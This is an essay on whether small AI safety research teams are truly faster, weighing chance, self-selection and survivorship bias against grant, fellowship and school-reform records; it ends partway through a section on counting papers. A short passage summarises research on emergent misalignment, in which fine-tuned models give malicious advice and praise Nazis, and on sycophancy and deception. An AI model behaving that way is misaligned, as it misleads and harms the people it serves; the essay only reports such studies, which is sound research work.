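# Selection effects and survivorship bias in crediting small team size for research speed

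## What is claimed about small safety teams

AI safety research is the study of how to build artificial intelligence systems that do not cause serious harm, whether through misuse or by pursuing goals their makers never intended. Much of the technical work is called alignment, which means getting a system to behave as people want. Researchers train models, look for bad behaviour in them, try to explain it and test remedies. Some work at the big AI developers. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, lists several separate safety teams at Google DeepMind alone. Others work at universities, government institutes or small non-profits, and a few work alone on grants.

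*The AI safety movement needs normies*, a critical account published by Transformer, traces the AI safety field's origins to the idea that a small group of very smart people, given enough money and computing power, can save the world. A related but more modest belief is that very small teams get more done than large ones, and do it faster, because they are small. If that is true, funders and laboratory directors should act on it, but small teams could also look fast for reasons unrelated to their size.

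Team size can mean the number of authors on a paper, members of a project group or people in a whole organisation. Research speed can mean the time from starting work on a question to getting a usable result, or the number of results per person per year. Output per head is the number of results in a period divided by the number of people who worked towards them, including those whose work produced no results.

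### Who makes the claim, and in what form

Written versions of the claim tend to be weaker than that, or mixed with a claim about talent. Safe Superintelligence comes closest to the full version. Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, founded the company with two others in 2024, and they promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" (Fortune, 2024). Its website describes "a lean, cracked team" ("cracked" is slang for extremely skilled) of the world's best engineers and researchers. Its pitch includes both smallness and speed, but a company that really hired the best people in the world should be quick at any size, which is a reason to doubt that smallness causes the speed.

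*Why not more small, intense research teams?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, asks why nobody fosters more teams of two to five people who work full-time on one problem, live close together and spend most of their working time in the same room. The poster thought such teams "plausibly" have more perspectives and motivation than individuals, and tighter feedback, more flexibility and easier hiring than larger organisations. This was a guess about research in general, and the poster gave no data. Two replies named causes other than size. One listed what such a team would need, including very strong members, since otherwise nobody would fund it. The other came from someone who had seen the arrangement work extremely well and credited really good management.

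*Ingredients for creating disruptive research teams* defines disruptive teams as those with an outsized effect on their field or on society. It guesses that they have fewer than 15 members, but allows that the true figure might be around 100. The guess rests largely on seven famous successes, among them the computer science laboratory at Xerox PARC, the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos and the partnership of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. These cases vary so much in size that they are a poor basis for a view about team size. The study acknowledges its method's limits, including the lack of a control group, and is unsure whether Los Alamos counts as one team. In every case, the accounts stressed how good the individual researchers were and how hard the leaders worked to recruit them.

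Someone who has run a team at more than one size can give better evidence. Nate Thomas, a leader of the non-profit laboratory Redwood Research, said its most important error so far was trying to scale up too quickly. He expected a smaller staff to get better management per person. But his claim is about a whole organisation, and he blamed fast growth under inexperienced managers. Growing more slowly to the same headcount might have gone well.

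Other writers want more small organisations without saying that they are faster. Hobbhahn (2023), in *There should be more AI safety orgs*, argued that existing organisations could not grow fast enough to absorb the available talent, and warned readers that he was biased because he had just started one. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, made a similar case in *AI safety undervalues founders*, though he wants those organisations to grow. ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* argues that outsiders can criticise the large laboratories, use different methods and study what the laboratories neglect. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* does mention speed, but it compares universities with better-resourced non-profits rather than small teams with large ones.

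The clearest written doubt comes from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on global catastrophic risks, many of them to individuals. In a public question session (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020), one of its managers wrote, "I tend to think it's hard for people to do great work independently." The manager cited the structure and mentorship that an organisation provides, and wanted a compelling case that no existing organisation would be a good home for the applicant. Colleagues disagreed, some because they worried more about the perverse incentives of established organisations, above all in academia. One participant replied that there was already a "proof of concept", since the founders of the existing safety organisations had no safety mentors either. Survivorship bias weakens this argument, because it includes only founders whose organisations exist and omits people who tried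 the same thing and gave up. The manager's doubt is also limited to people working alone, and a team of four can provide some of the structure and criticism that one person lacks.

### Results that people credit to small groups

The belief rests mostly on examples. In an interview with Owain Evans, director of the non-profit TruthfulAI, Qureshi (2026) credited him and his team with several of the field's best-known recent findings. One is emergent misalignment, in which researchers gave a well-behaved language model a little extra training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing code with hidden security holes, and the model then behaved badly in general, giving malicious advice and praising Nazis. Another is subliminal learning, in which a model trained to prefer owls produced sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, even though the researchers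 had filtered out any numbers associated with owls. A third is persona vectors, a model's internal representations of traits such as sycophancy, which researchers can monitor and turn up or down.

The papers have short author lists. The first version of the emergent misalignment paper, from February 2025, had eight authors, from TruthfulAI, University College London, Warsaw University of Technology, the University of Toronto and elsewhere. The subliminal learning paper of July 2025 also has eight, including staff of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and members of its Fellows Program for outside researchers. Persona vectors has five, some of them from Anthropic and its fellows. A 2026 study by three authors in the same program, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, used AI agents as alignment researchers to look for ways to mitigate ten kinds of alignment failure.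 For deception, its featured case, the agents' best method beat ideas from experienced human researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

These teams are small when measured by authors, with three to eight people each. Measured by organisation, they vary: TruthfulAI is a small non-profit, while Anthropic is one of the largest AI developers, so a tally by organisation would count the three-author study as a success for a very large one. The size of the project group is harder to determine, because it includes anyone who supervised, built tools or ran the computers without being listed as an author. In the study of AI agents, the agents themselves did a good deal of the research. Reliable figures for whole organisations don't exist either. In the discussion of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), the analyst explained that the count for each non-technical organisation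 relied on a guess at what fraction of its staff worked on AI safety. A reader also objected that the count included Google DeepMind but left out the safety teams at Anthropic and OpenAI.

The emergent misalignment finding fits the small-team story fairly well. OpenAI's researchers replicated it after Evans and his collaborators had published it, so a group with far fewer resources made the discovery before a company that trains the models. This is some evidence against a common worry about outside groups. One contributor to *Have we already lost* expressed that worry by calling technical work without access to a frontier model "hard-mode", because many of the interesting behaviours do not appear in small models. But interviewers invite people who have found something, not the other groups of eight that started in the same year with an equally odd idea that led nowhere. Readers can't estimate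 how often small teams succeed from this example without counting those groups too.

### Why size could matter in itself

One reason to expect small teams to waste less time is that fewer pairs of people need to talk. If everyone in a group of n people must coordinate with everyone else, there are n(n−1)/2 such pairs. Four people make 6 pairs, twelve make 66, and forty make 780, so going from four people to forty multiplies the number of pairs by 130.

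To see how this affects speed, suppose each pair needs half an hour of conversation a week and everyone works forty hours.

| People | Pairs | Hours of talk per person | Hours left per person | Hours left for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 38.5 | 154 |
| 12 | 66 | 5.5 | 34.5 | 414 |
| 40 | 780 | 19.5 | 20.5 | 820 |

Each member of the group of four has nearly twice as many hours for research as each member of the group of forty. If each group takes on a project that needs 800 hours of work and divides perfectly, the four need more than five weeks, the twelve about two, and the forty slightly under one. The small team is therefore much faster by output per head, but the large team finishes sooner. On these assumptions, a group's total research hours stop growing at about forty people, and each new member beyond 41 takes up more of the group's time than he or she adds.

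The fund managers quoted above had faced this problem themselves. The five of them formed 10 pairs, and a sixth manager would have raised that to 15. One wrote that the effort of coordinating was the main reason the Long-Term Future Fund had not added people, and suggested splitting into two sub-teams, one for small grants and one for large.

That suggestion points to the weak assumption in the arithmetic, that everybody must talk to everybody. If forty people are split into ten groups of four, and one member of each group speaks for it, there are 60 pairs inside the groups and 45 among the ten speakers, for a total of 105 instead of 780. A large organisation can therefore get most of the benefit by dividing its staff this way, so the argument from coordination supports small project groups much more than it supports small organisations.

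Division of labour can offset the coordination costs of a larger team. A team of twelve can include one person who only builds tools and another who only raises money, which saves the others time. Larger institutions also own equipment. One sceptic of small teams on LessWrong pointed to a clinical engineering department at Cambridge with some 36,000 devices at a single site. How much these advantages help depends on whether the work can be divided. Some alignment researchers think that research leadership hardly can be, because each person able to lead research has their own direction. Four leaders would therefore explore four directions, and would not finish any of them in a quarter of the time one leader would take. If they are right, a larger team saves little elapsed time, which strengthens the case for small ones.

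### Four rivals, and two ways for talent to matter

Team size could matter, but four other things could make small teams look faster even if it did not. First, the results of small groups vary more than those of large ones, so some small groups will look brilliant by chance. Second, strong researchers may choose small teams and would have done well anywhere. This self-selection is one kind of selection effect, a difference between groups that comes from who joined them rather than what the groups do. Third, there may be survivorship bias, the error of judging only the cases that lasted or got noticed, because small teams that fail tend to disappear without a paper or a press release. Fourth, small teams may crowd into young subfields, where the first problems are easy and anybody would make quick progress.

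Self-selection needs more care than the rest because talent can be involved in two ways. Suppose a researcher who has done excellent work for years at a large laboratory leaves to found a group of four, which also does excellent work. If she left because her reputation let her raise the money, her ability is a confounder, meaning that it influences both team size and results and so makes size look like a cause when it may not be one. Sutskever's move from OpenAI to his own company fits this pattern.

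In a second version of the example, her three colleagues are just as able, but they joined only because the group was small, after turning down every large laboratory that approached them. Their ability still explains much of the output, but size deserves some credit because it attracted them. Ability is a mediator here, a step on the path from cause to effect.

This distinction affects any statistical comparison that tries to "control for talent". If talent is a confounder, leaving it out attributes the effect of the founder's skill to team size. Adjusting for talent when it is a mediator removes part of the real effect of size. A real group of four will usually be a mixture, with a founder who could have worked anywhere and colleagues who joined because the group was small, and the publication list looks the same in either case.

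### Three decisions that need different answers

The question of whether small teams are better includes at least three others: whether a funder should back small teams, whether the head of a laboratory should split existing staff into small groups, and whether a researcher should join one. Selection effects matter differently for each.

In a hypothetical example, people in small groups each produce three results a year and people in large groups each produce two. Stronger people choosing small groups accounts for 0.75 of the difference, and group size accounts for the other 0.25. The people in small groups would then have each produced 2.75 results a year in a large group.

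A laboratory head with forty average staff sees the gap, splits them into ten groups of four and hopes for forty extra results a year, but gets ten. The staff are the same people, so the split can add only the effect of size. Small groups might help the head recruit later, but that gain would come from new people and take time to show.

A funder is in a different position because it chooses people as well as team sizes. It pays for a group of four and gets twelve results a year, where four average laboratory staff would give it eight. The reason for the difference hardly matters to the funder's own portfolio, because if strong people gather in small teams, backing small teams is a cheap way to find them. One fund manager, asked how to spend a billion dollars, proposed starting with at least $10 million each for the top 20 or so people to build an "exoskeleton" around themselves. The gain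 may be smaller if the funder cares about the whole field. If the grant drew the four out of a laboratory, the laboratory lost eleven results and the field gained one. If they would otherwise have left safety research, the field gained all twelve. The second case does occur. The doubting manager at the fund agreed that competition for places had become severe, and had often seen extremely talented applicants to AI doctoral programmes get rejected.

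The funder's advantage also depends on reaching strong teams before other funders do. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, who has recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, warns donors that the obviously good opportunities probably already have funding, and that what remains is what other funders passed over. He advises donors to back people whose work they know firsthand. A donor who funds small teams just because small teams have a good record may end up funding teams that did not contribute to that record.

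A researcher considering a small team would bring her own ability with her, so she would not gain the part of the gap that comes from other people's talent. If she is average, she can expect to go from 2 results a year to 2.25, plus whatever she learns from stronger colleagues, which could be a lot. She also takes a risk that the funder does not, because she has only one job at a time. The Long-Term Future Fund says it willingly backs projects that will probably fail, and it can do so because it makes many grants and doesn't renew the ones that clearly aren't working. The teams she has heard of are also mostly the ones that succeeded.

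## What chance alone would produce

Chance is the easiest of the four rival explanations to quantify, because the calculation needs no data about real teams. It relies on the fact that an average over a few people varies more than an average over many. Washington Monthly's *Why the best performing schools are small schools* (2013) illustrates this with a coin. A fair coin will come up 100% heads one time in four if flipped twice, but in practice never if flipped a hundred times.

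The exact rule is that if one person's output has standard deviation σ (roughly the typical distance of a value from the average), the average output of a team of n people has standard deviation σ/√n. The French mathematician Abraham de Moivre published this rule in 1730. Howard Wainer's *The Most Dangerous Equation* (2007) blamed ignorance of it for billions of dollars in losses over the centuries.

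If each person's output varies independently with standard deviation σ, the variances add, so the total output of n people has variance nσ². Dividing the total by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n, so the average has standard deviation σ/√n. For a team of four, that is half the standard deviation of one person's output, and for a team of 100 it is a tenth, so the smaller team's average has five times the standard deviation of the larger team's.

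Small groups are therefore overrepresented at both ends of any ranking by average. One of Wainer's examples is a map of kidney cancer in American counties. The counties with the lowest rates and those with the highest are mostly rural and in the Midwest, South and West, often next to each other, so clean air and fresh food are a poor explanation for the low rates. A county of 100 people with no cancer deaths is in the lowest group, and a single death would put it among the highest.

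### Eight hundred researchers, twice

Suppose every researcher in a field has a 5% chance each year of producing one notable result, whatever the size of their team. If 800 of them work in 200 teams of four and another 800 work in eight teams of 100, each group of 800 can expect 40 results a year, so team size has no effect on output per researcher in this example.

| | 200 teams of 4 | 8 teams of 100 |
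|---|---|---|
| Expected results a year, all teams | 40 | 40 |
| True output per head | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation of a team's output per head | 0.109 | 0.022 |
| Teams with no result | about 163 | almost always none |
| Teams with at least one result | about 37 | almost always all 8 |
| Output per head of the best team | usually 0.50 | about 0.08 |

The chance that all four members of a small team get no result is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, which gives the 163 teams without results. A small team with one result has 0.25 results per person, and about three of the 37 teams with results have two or more. A team of 100 expects five results, and the luckiest of eight such teams will have about eight. It would need 25 to match a small team with one result, and the odds against that are worse than ten billion to one.

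A ranking of all 208 teams by output per head would therefore start with 37 small teams. The eight large teams would come next, and the other 163 small teams would tie at zero. Anyone who read only the top of the list would conclude that small teams are several times as productive as large ones.

If a funder backed those 37 winning teams for a second year, their 148 people would produce about seven results, the same as any other 148 people, and about 30 of the teams would produce nothing. Wainer describes the same pattern among small hospitals, which win praise for exemplary performance and then fall back towards the average, which people attribute to fame having overloaded them.

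A run of successes is harder to attribute to luck than a single success, but easier than it looks. By chance, about one of the 200 small teams would have a result in each of three consecutive years. A team of eight would have a 4% chance of three or more results in two years, so a field with a hundred such teams should contain about four of them. At these odds, several findings in quick succession, such as those that Qureshi credited to Owain Evans and his team, could be luck. But the 5% annual chance per researcher is an invented figure, and the answer depends heavily on it. If one researcher in a hundred makes a finding of that quality each year, the team's chance of three in two years falls to about 1 in 2,000, and skill becomes a much better explanation than luck. Even then, the findings would not show whether the team succeeded because of its members' skill or its size.

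### When the silent teams disappear

Now suppose that outsiders never hear of the 163 teams without a result. The remaining teams have 148 members and 40 results, or about 0.27 results per member. The true figure is 0.05, so the visible record overstates small teams' output per member by a factor of more than five.

This effect barely raises the rate for large teams. In an average year, 760 of the 800 people in large teams also produce nothing, but each has a teammate who did produce something, so they remain on a staff list and are counted in the denominator. The small teams also have 760 unsuccessful people, but 652 of them belong to teams that are missing from the record. An observer would compare a rate of 0.27 for small teams with 0.05 for large ones and see a huge advantage for small teams, although every person in the field had the same odds.

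An observer who is aware of half of the silent teams would have a smaller error, but the small-team average would still be about 0.08 results per head per year, which is two thirds too high. A longer period also reduces the error, because fewer teams stay silent throughout. Over three years, about 92 of the 200 teams would have at least one result, and those teams would average 0.11, a little over twice the true rate. Survivorship bias therefore inflates the apparent speed of young organisations most, because they have had only a year or two to produce anything. Finding out how often real safety teams fall silent would require grant records.

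### Unequal talent and shared luck

Real researchers do not have equal odds. Suppose that one in ten has a 32% chance of a notable result each year and the others have 2%, which still averages 5%, and that people land in teams at random. The first year's ranking doesn't change, because a person picked at random still has a 5% chance of success. But the 37 teams at the top now contain more than their share of talented people, so they would average about 0.09 notable results per person the next year instead of falling back to 0.05. A funder who picks last year's winners therefore does better than average, but gets less than the 0.27 that attracted the money, and the gain comes from talented people who landed in small teams by chance.

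Output can also be uneven. Suppose one person in a hundred produces five results in a year and everybody else produces none. The average is again 0.05, but only about eight of the 200 small teams have any results, and those eight average nearly 1.3 per head. If the other small teams are left out of the record, the overstatement grows from five times to about 25. About three of the eight large teams would also have no results that year, because they would have no such person. The more a field depends on rare, very productive people, the less we can learn about a typical small team from a list of successful ones.

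Shared luck weakens the pattern. De Moivre's rule assumes that one member's success doesn't make a colleague's more likely, but people who share a director, a codebase and a research bet tend to succeed or fail together. If each member's output has variance σ² and any two members' outputs have correlation ρ, the variance of the average for a team of n is (σ²/n)(1 + (n−1)ρ). With ρ at 0.1, the average for a team of 100 varies about as much as it would for nine independent people, and the average for a team of four about as much as for three. The small team's average then has 1.7 times the standard deviation of the large team's, compared with five times if outputs were independent, so large teams can also reach the extremes.

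Shared luck would not bring large teams back to the top of the list, because there are so few of them. Even if all 208 teams drew their scores from the same distribution, a small team would still come first 200 times out of 208. Small teams dominate any list of winners partly because their averages vary more and partly because the same number of people makes 25 times as many small teams as large ones.

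### The small schools

In the 1990s, American reformers came to believe that large high schools were failing and that smaller ones would teach better. Wainer and Harris Zwerling checked this belief against test scores from Pennsylvania. They looked at the best 50 of the 1,662 schools with fifth-grade reading scores, about 3% of the total. If size made no difference, about 3% of those 50 should have come from the smallest 3% of schools. Six of them did, or 12%, which is four times the expected share.

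Of the worst 50 schools, nine were among the 50 smallest. Across all the schools, the line relating enrolment to fifth-grade scores was nearly flat. In the eleventh grade it sloped upward, so pupils at larger schools did better on average. But small schools were still unusually common at both extremes. Wainer suggested that a very small high school can't offer as broad a curriculum or as many specialist teachers.

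Small schools still received large donations. The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation began supporting them on a large scale in the late 1990s, and the Annenberg Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation and the federal Department of Education also funded them. Wainer's figure of about $1.7 billion by 2001 covers all of the Gates Foundation's education grants. Bloom and Unterman (2014), in *Can Small High Schools of Choice Improve Educational Prospects for Disadvantaged Students?*, put its grants for small schools at roughly $647 million by 2005.

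Wainer held that the donors had acted on the small schools at the top of the rankings and missed those at the bottom. He quoted no donor saying so, and the foundation gave a different reason. Its programme director for education told Rethinking Schools, in *The Gates Foundation and Small Schools*, that "size is an enabler", because pupils and adults in a small school get to know each other. The rankings may have made small schools attractive without being the only reason to fund them.

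Early results were disappointing. Wainer cites Mountlake Terrace High School near Seattle, which used a Gates grant of almost a million dollars to divide its 1,800 pupils among five schools. Each had fewer teachers, and pupils complained that some were teaching subjects they didn't really know. In October 2005 the foundation announced that it was moving away from such conversions. A national study presented the following year found that smaller schools would have brought urban and minority pupils no significant advantage, according to Education Week (2006). A spokeswoman for the foundation did not dispute that size alone was insufficient, but said that its newly created small schools were getting much better results than the large schools it had divided.

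Bill Gates (2009) reached much the same conclusion in his *2009 Annual Letter* about more than $2 billion of high-school grants, which had paid for changes in teaching and curriculum as well as size. He wrote that many of the small schools had not raised achievement significantly, and that creating a new school had worked better than changing an old one. Many of the schools had better attendance and graduation rates than comparable schools, but in most cases the foundation fell short of its goal of preparing pupils for college.

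### The New York admission lotteries

New York City opened more than 200 small high schools between 2002 and 2008 and closed 31 large failing ones. Bloom and Unterman studied 84 of the new schools, which took about 100 to 120 pupils per grade and did not select by ability. Comparing their pupils with pupils elsewhere would have risked self-selection bias, since families who seek out a new school may be more motivated. The city's admissions system happened to solve this problem.

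Pupils ranked up to 12 schools, and a computer placed the pupils in random order, subject to each school's priorities. The small schools gave preference to pupils who lived nearby and, among those, to pupils who had already made contact. Bloom and Unterman illustrate the process with a school that has 120 places. Eighty applicants from the top priority group get in first, and 160 applicants in the next group compete for the other 40 places. Only the random order decides which of them get in, so the 40 who do and the 120 who don't should differ only by luck.

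Bloom and Unterman pooled 192 such lotteries from the three classes that entered high school in 2005, 2006 and 2007. Of the 12,130 pupils, 5,020 won their first lottery and 7,110 lost. Winners and losers matched closely on race, poverty and earlier test scores. Some losers got into another small school lower on their list, so the researchers used the lottery as an instrument, dividing the difference in results by the difference in attendance at small schools that the lottery had caused. For example, if winning raised attendance by 50 percentage points and graduation by 5, they would infer that attending raised graduation by 10 percentage points.

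In the actual data, 70.4% of those who attended a small school because they had won graduated within four years, against 60.9% of comparable losers. This gain of 9.5 percentage points was about half the city's graduation gap between white pupils and pupils of colour. The gains in the three classes were 8.3, 11.2 and 9.5 points. About a fifth of the pupils were missing from the data by the end of the four years, at nearly the same rate in both groups. When the researchers counted all of them as non-graduates, the gain was still 8.5 points.

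The share of pupils whose English score exempted them from remedial classes at the City University of New York rose from 33.4% to 40.2%, but the share who met that standard in mathematics did not change. *Small High Schools and Student Achievement* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Hu and Pathak, 2013) used the same admissions system with a different sample and method, and found higher mathematics scores as well as gains in graduation and college entry. A longer follow-up by MDRC, the non-profit research firm where Bloom and Unterman worked, covered 16,000 pupils until six years after their scheduled graduation. *Long-Term Findings Show New York City's Small High Schools Boost Postsecondary Enrollment* (MDRC, 2026) reports that small schools raised college entry by 9.5 points and four-year degrees by 2.5 points. They had no effect on employment or earnings, although many of the former pupils were still studying.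 The Gates Foundation helped pay for the MDRC research but did not influence who won the lotteries.

The lotteries made the pupils comparable, but they did not isolate the effect of school size. Founders had to win a competition for proposals to open one of these schools, and they then hired new staff, found community partners and received start-up money. Their teachers were also less experienced, with 37.8% in their first three years of teaching, against 22.8% at the schools attended by pupils who lost the lottery. Bloom and Unterman concluded that they could not tell which of these differences had caused the gain. Bloom, Unterman and colleagues (2020) later tested particular features of the schools in *Lessons from New York City*, but most of the gain remained unexplained.

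Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues give size more credit. Several organisations had set up the schools, each in its own way, and the gains were broadly similar across them, which suggested that size mattered more than the details. The inference is reasonable but weak, because all of these organisations followed the same principles from the Gates Foundation. An earlier study that Bloom and Unterman cite suggests otherwise. It compared pupils by how far they lived from a small school, and estimated that New York's small schools from the 1990s had lowered graduation rates while those opened after 2002 had raised them. Both groups of schools were small, so something other than size must account for the difference.

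The lotteries also have a selection effect. A school holds a lottery only if it has more applicants than places, so Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues could study only 108 of the 151 new programmes. They say their estimates show what such schools can do, not the overall effect of small schools. If families can recognise a good school, the unpopular schools probably did worse.

Even so, the small-schools movement was partly right. Jack Schneider (2016), in *Small Schools*, argued that it hadn't failed, and blamed its backers for expecting a change of size to be enough. Wainer's objection to the rankings was also correct. Small schools would have appeared at the top of the Pennsylvania list if smallness helped or if it did nothing, and the eleventh-grade scores show that they appeared there even when larger schools did better on average, so the pattern isn't evidence for any of the three. Discrediting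 it didn't settle whether small schools help, and it took a lottery to make progress on that question. Similarly, chance could have produced much of the list of celebrated findings from small safety teams, and small teams might still be faster.

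## What the records of AI safety grants and papers show

Measuring how often small safety teams fail requires finding the ones that failed. The obvious sources are the records of funders, fellowships and conferences, but each omits some of the people an investigator would need to count.

### Planes that never came back

In the Second World War, the American military was inclined to armour the parts of its bombers that had the most hits when the planes returned. The statistician Abraham Wald assumed that hits fell evenly over a plane, so he concluded that the parts with few hits were the vulnerable ones, because planes hit there had crashed. In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman found little evidence for the popular version, in which Wald advises the generals and they obey, but a colleague of Wald's did confirm the reasoning.

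Wald could draw conclusions about the missing planes because he knew how many had taken off. In one worked example, 400 bombers flew, 320 came back untouched, 60 came back with hits and 20 were lost. If enemy fire caused every loss, 80 planes were hit. If every hit was equally dangerous, a plane had about an 85% chance of surviving each one. Nobody knows how many small AI safety teams have started, so the same calculation can't be done for them.

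Jerker Denrell, a professor of organisational behaviour at Stanford, applied the same reasoning to companies. Krakovsky (2004) reports that the idea came to him at a seminar on serial entrepreneurs. The speaker said that they were unusually persistent and could win support for projects that most others doubted. Denrell thought that spectacular failure would require the same qualities. Firms that take big risks tend to do either very well or very badly, while cautious firms end up in the middle. The firms that do very badly close or change course, so anyone who studies only the remaining firms will conclude that risk improves performance, even if it does nothing for the average firm.

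Denrell also argued that this illusion makes concentrating resources on one bet look better than it is, and a group of four that spends two years on one odd idea is making a very concentrated bet. He attributed at least half the problem to missing data. Some experts on "best practices" told him they hadn't looked at failures because they were interested in success. He attributed much of the rest to hindsight, because people call a manager's gamble visionary or reckless depending on whether it worked.

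### What became of 23 grants

A funder's list of grants is one of the few records that include failures, because the funder writes it before anyone knows how the projects will turn out. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere followed up the grants that the Long-Term Future Fund made in November 2018 and April 2019. The grantees had had at least two years to produce something. He left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest and rated the other 23.

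| Rating | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

He briefly searched for each grantee on Google and on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two forums where people in the field post their work. He judged each grant by whether it had achieved its stated purpose or something equally valuable. The table covers small projects in general, and only some were research. One of the successes was a YouTube channel on AI alignment, whose average audience per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Another grant kept a community centre in Moscow open.

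The six grants with very little information took 36% of the money. They averaged about $48,000, against $30,000 for the others, so small grant size doesn't explain the missing information. If all six failed, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) met expectations, and if all six succeeded, 17 did (74%). Leaving them out gives 11 of 17, or 65%, which is at most about a third too high. This error is much smaller than the fivefold one in the invented field of silent teams, because most projects here left some trace and the investigator began with a list. A reader who had heard only about the six grants that beat expectations would have put the success rate at 100%.

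Sempere first took silence as a sign of failure. When he followed up with some of the silent grantees, he found that several had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to judge. He didn't follow up with all of them, so nobody knows how many of the six failed. Counting every quiet team as a failure is the opposite error to survivorship bias, and it makes small teams look worse than they are.

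He also noticed that grantees with a track record in the task they applied for seemed to do significantly better. He suggested that people often pursue some direction for free, show that they can do it, and then get paid for it. In that case they had the ability before the grant, so the grant doesn't fully explain their later results.

In a discussion of the results he added that individuals had done better than organisations, although there were few organisations to compare. This is the study's only direct comparison by size, and it is too weak to use. Even if the 23 grants had been split evenly between individuals and organisations, the two success rates would have had to differ by nearly 60 percentage points for the comparison to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. He thought the individual researchers who did less well had mostly had vaguer plans, but warned that he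 might be calling their plans vague because they hadn't worked out, which is the habit Denrell described.

Sempere shared his grant-by-grant ratings only with some of the fund's managers. He feared that publishing them would hurt researchers who had taken a reasonable risk and produced nothing, and that some of his verdicts would be wrong. Those are good reasons, but they also lead to survivorship bias, because considerate people will publish lists of successes but not of failures.

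### What funders have published since

One of the fund's managers had expected to check on past grants mainly when the same people applied again. That makes sense for a manager with little time, since the result then affects a decision. But people who gave up don't reapply, so these checks mostly cover the grantees who carried on.

In 2022 an outside critic found that EA Funds, which the fund was part of, had received roughly $50 million and made hundreds of grants without publishing any assessment of their results. The critic learned of Sempere's study only afterward, and thought that one review of about two dozen grants changed little. Someone who worked on the fund's grants replied, agreeing that the scarcity of assessments was sad and wishing for more time to do public retrospectives.

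The fund's reports list its grants but seldom their results, and they have become harder to search. For late 2021, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported 34 grantees, only two of whom asked not to have a public report. For the 11 months to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues reported 141 grants paid. Twenty-five grantees asked for anonymity and another 13 did not want a public report. These 38 received about $1.3 million, roughly a fifth of the money the managers had recommended. Someone repeating Sempere's method today could not search for these grantees by name.

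Asking grantees directly also leaves gaps in the record. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which runs a general grants programme only partly related to AI, asked its grantees for news after one and three years. *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* reports that many did not reply, and that for many others the request had gone to spam. A missing reply can therefore mean that the project had ended, the researcher was busy or the email was filtered.

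The Long-Term Future Fund is closing. According to the fund's *Closing the LTFF*, its managers are passing the remaining balance to a new AI fund and will keep control over how up to three-quarters of that money is spent. Their application files are probably among the best lists of proposed safety projects, because they include rejected applicants.

### Fellows and closures

Fellowships have better records than funders because they know exactly whom they admitted. MATS, a training programme, pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors for about 12 weeks and offers some of them a further six months or more. Its May 2026 analysis, *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, counts the fellows in each cohort who have since published at least once. Each fellow appears only under the latest stage they completed.

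| Cohort | Main programme only | Stayed for the extension |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 of 26 | 19 of 25 |
| 6 | 26 of 42 | 31 of 33 |
| 7 | 19 of 27 | 37 of 46 |
| 8 | 10 of 21 | 47 of 75 |

The older cohorts, 5 to 7, have had the most time to publish, but 53 of their 199 fellows (about 27%) have no publication on record. They are talented people with good mentors. The programme's website advertises more than 215 publications but does not mention these fellows.

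In cohorts 5 to 7, about 84% of those who stayed on had published, compared with 62% of those who left after the main programme. The extra months surely helped, but mentors and staff also chose whom to keep, and no one can separate the effect of the extra time from the effect of selection using these figures. Comparisons between small and large teams have the same problem.

Surveys give a more favourable picture of employment. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* followed 36 fellows who had stayed on, and 17% had not found a job five months after they finished. When MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, only four of the respondents it could match to a cohort came from that group, and all four reported working for an AI safety organisation. Some of those without jobs may have found work in the meantime, but MATS treats the survey as an upper limit because people who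 are doing well are more likely to answer. The bias seems smaller for publications. About 74% of respondents from cohorts 6 and 7 reported at least one, compared with 76% in the programme's own count, although the count includes several more months of work.

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* collected more than 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowship programmes and found that about 80% were still working in AI safety. The analyst judged quickly and by eye who counted, and offered the figure only as a rough indication. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't measure what the alumni produced, and the study did not look at team size.

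In its call for applicants for summer 2026, MATS reported that 10% of its pre-2025 alumni had co-founded "active AI safety startups". This figure excludes startups that had closed, so it would still be 10% if another 10% of alumni had founded companies that folded.

A few organisations do announce that they are closing. Arkose, a non-profit that brought experienced machine-learning professionals into safety research, closed for lack of money. It held one-on-one calls with 311 of them, and 78% said the first call sped up their involvement in the field. One reader thought Arkose had been doing a good job, and regretted that funders explain so little about the applications they reject. When the support group behind *Shutting down AI Safety Support* closed, a reader who called it beloved and valuable asked for a fuller explanation. It is unusual to find an account as detailed as *Retrospective*,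 which sets out lessons from the failed alignment start-up AISafety.com.

A small start-up that built AI research agents closed in 2026. Its founder reported raising its average score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month, using about $30,000 of computing. That was fast work for a tiny group, but the founder struggled to make a usable product, burned out and stopped when no funder stepped in. The team is hard to classify as a success or a failure because it would be missing from a list of surviving organisations but might deserve a place in a list of quick results.

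So closure is a poor measure of failure, and these notices don't count closures reliably. An organisation with a website, staff and donors has people to notify when it closes, but four researchers on a six-month grant can take other jobs without announcing that their team has ended.

### Who gets credit for a paper

Published papers are easier to count than failed projects. In 2026 a group of analysts examined all 55,794 papers that the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, had accepted since 2019. They used a language model to classify the papers by title and abstract, and it labelled 2,328 as AI safety. They then searched the full texts for links to a list of known safety organisations, programmes and funders, and found one in about 600 papers.

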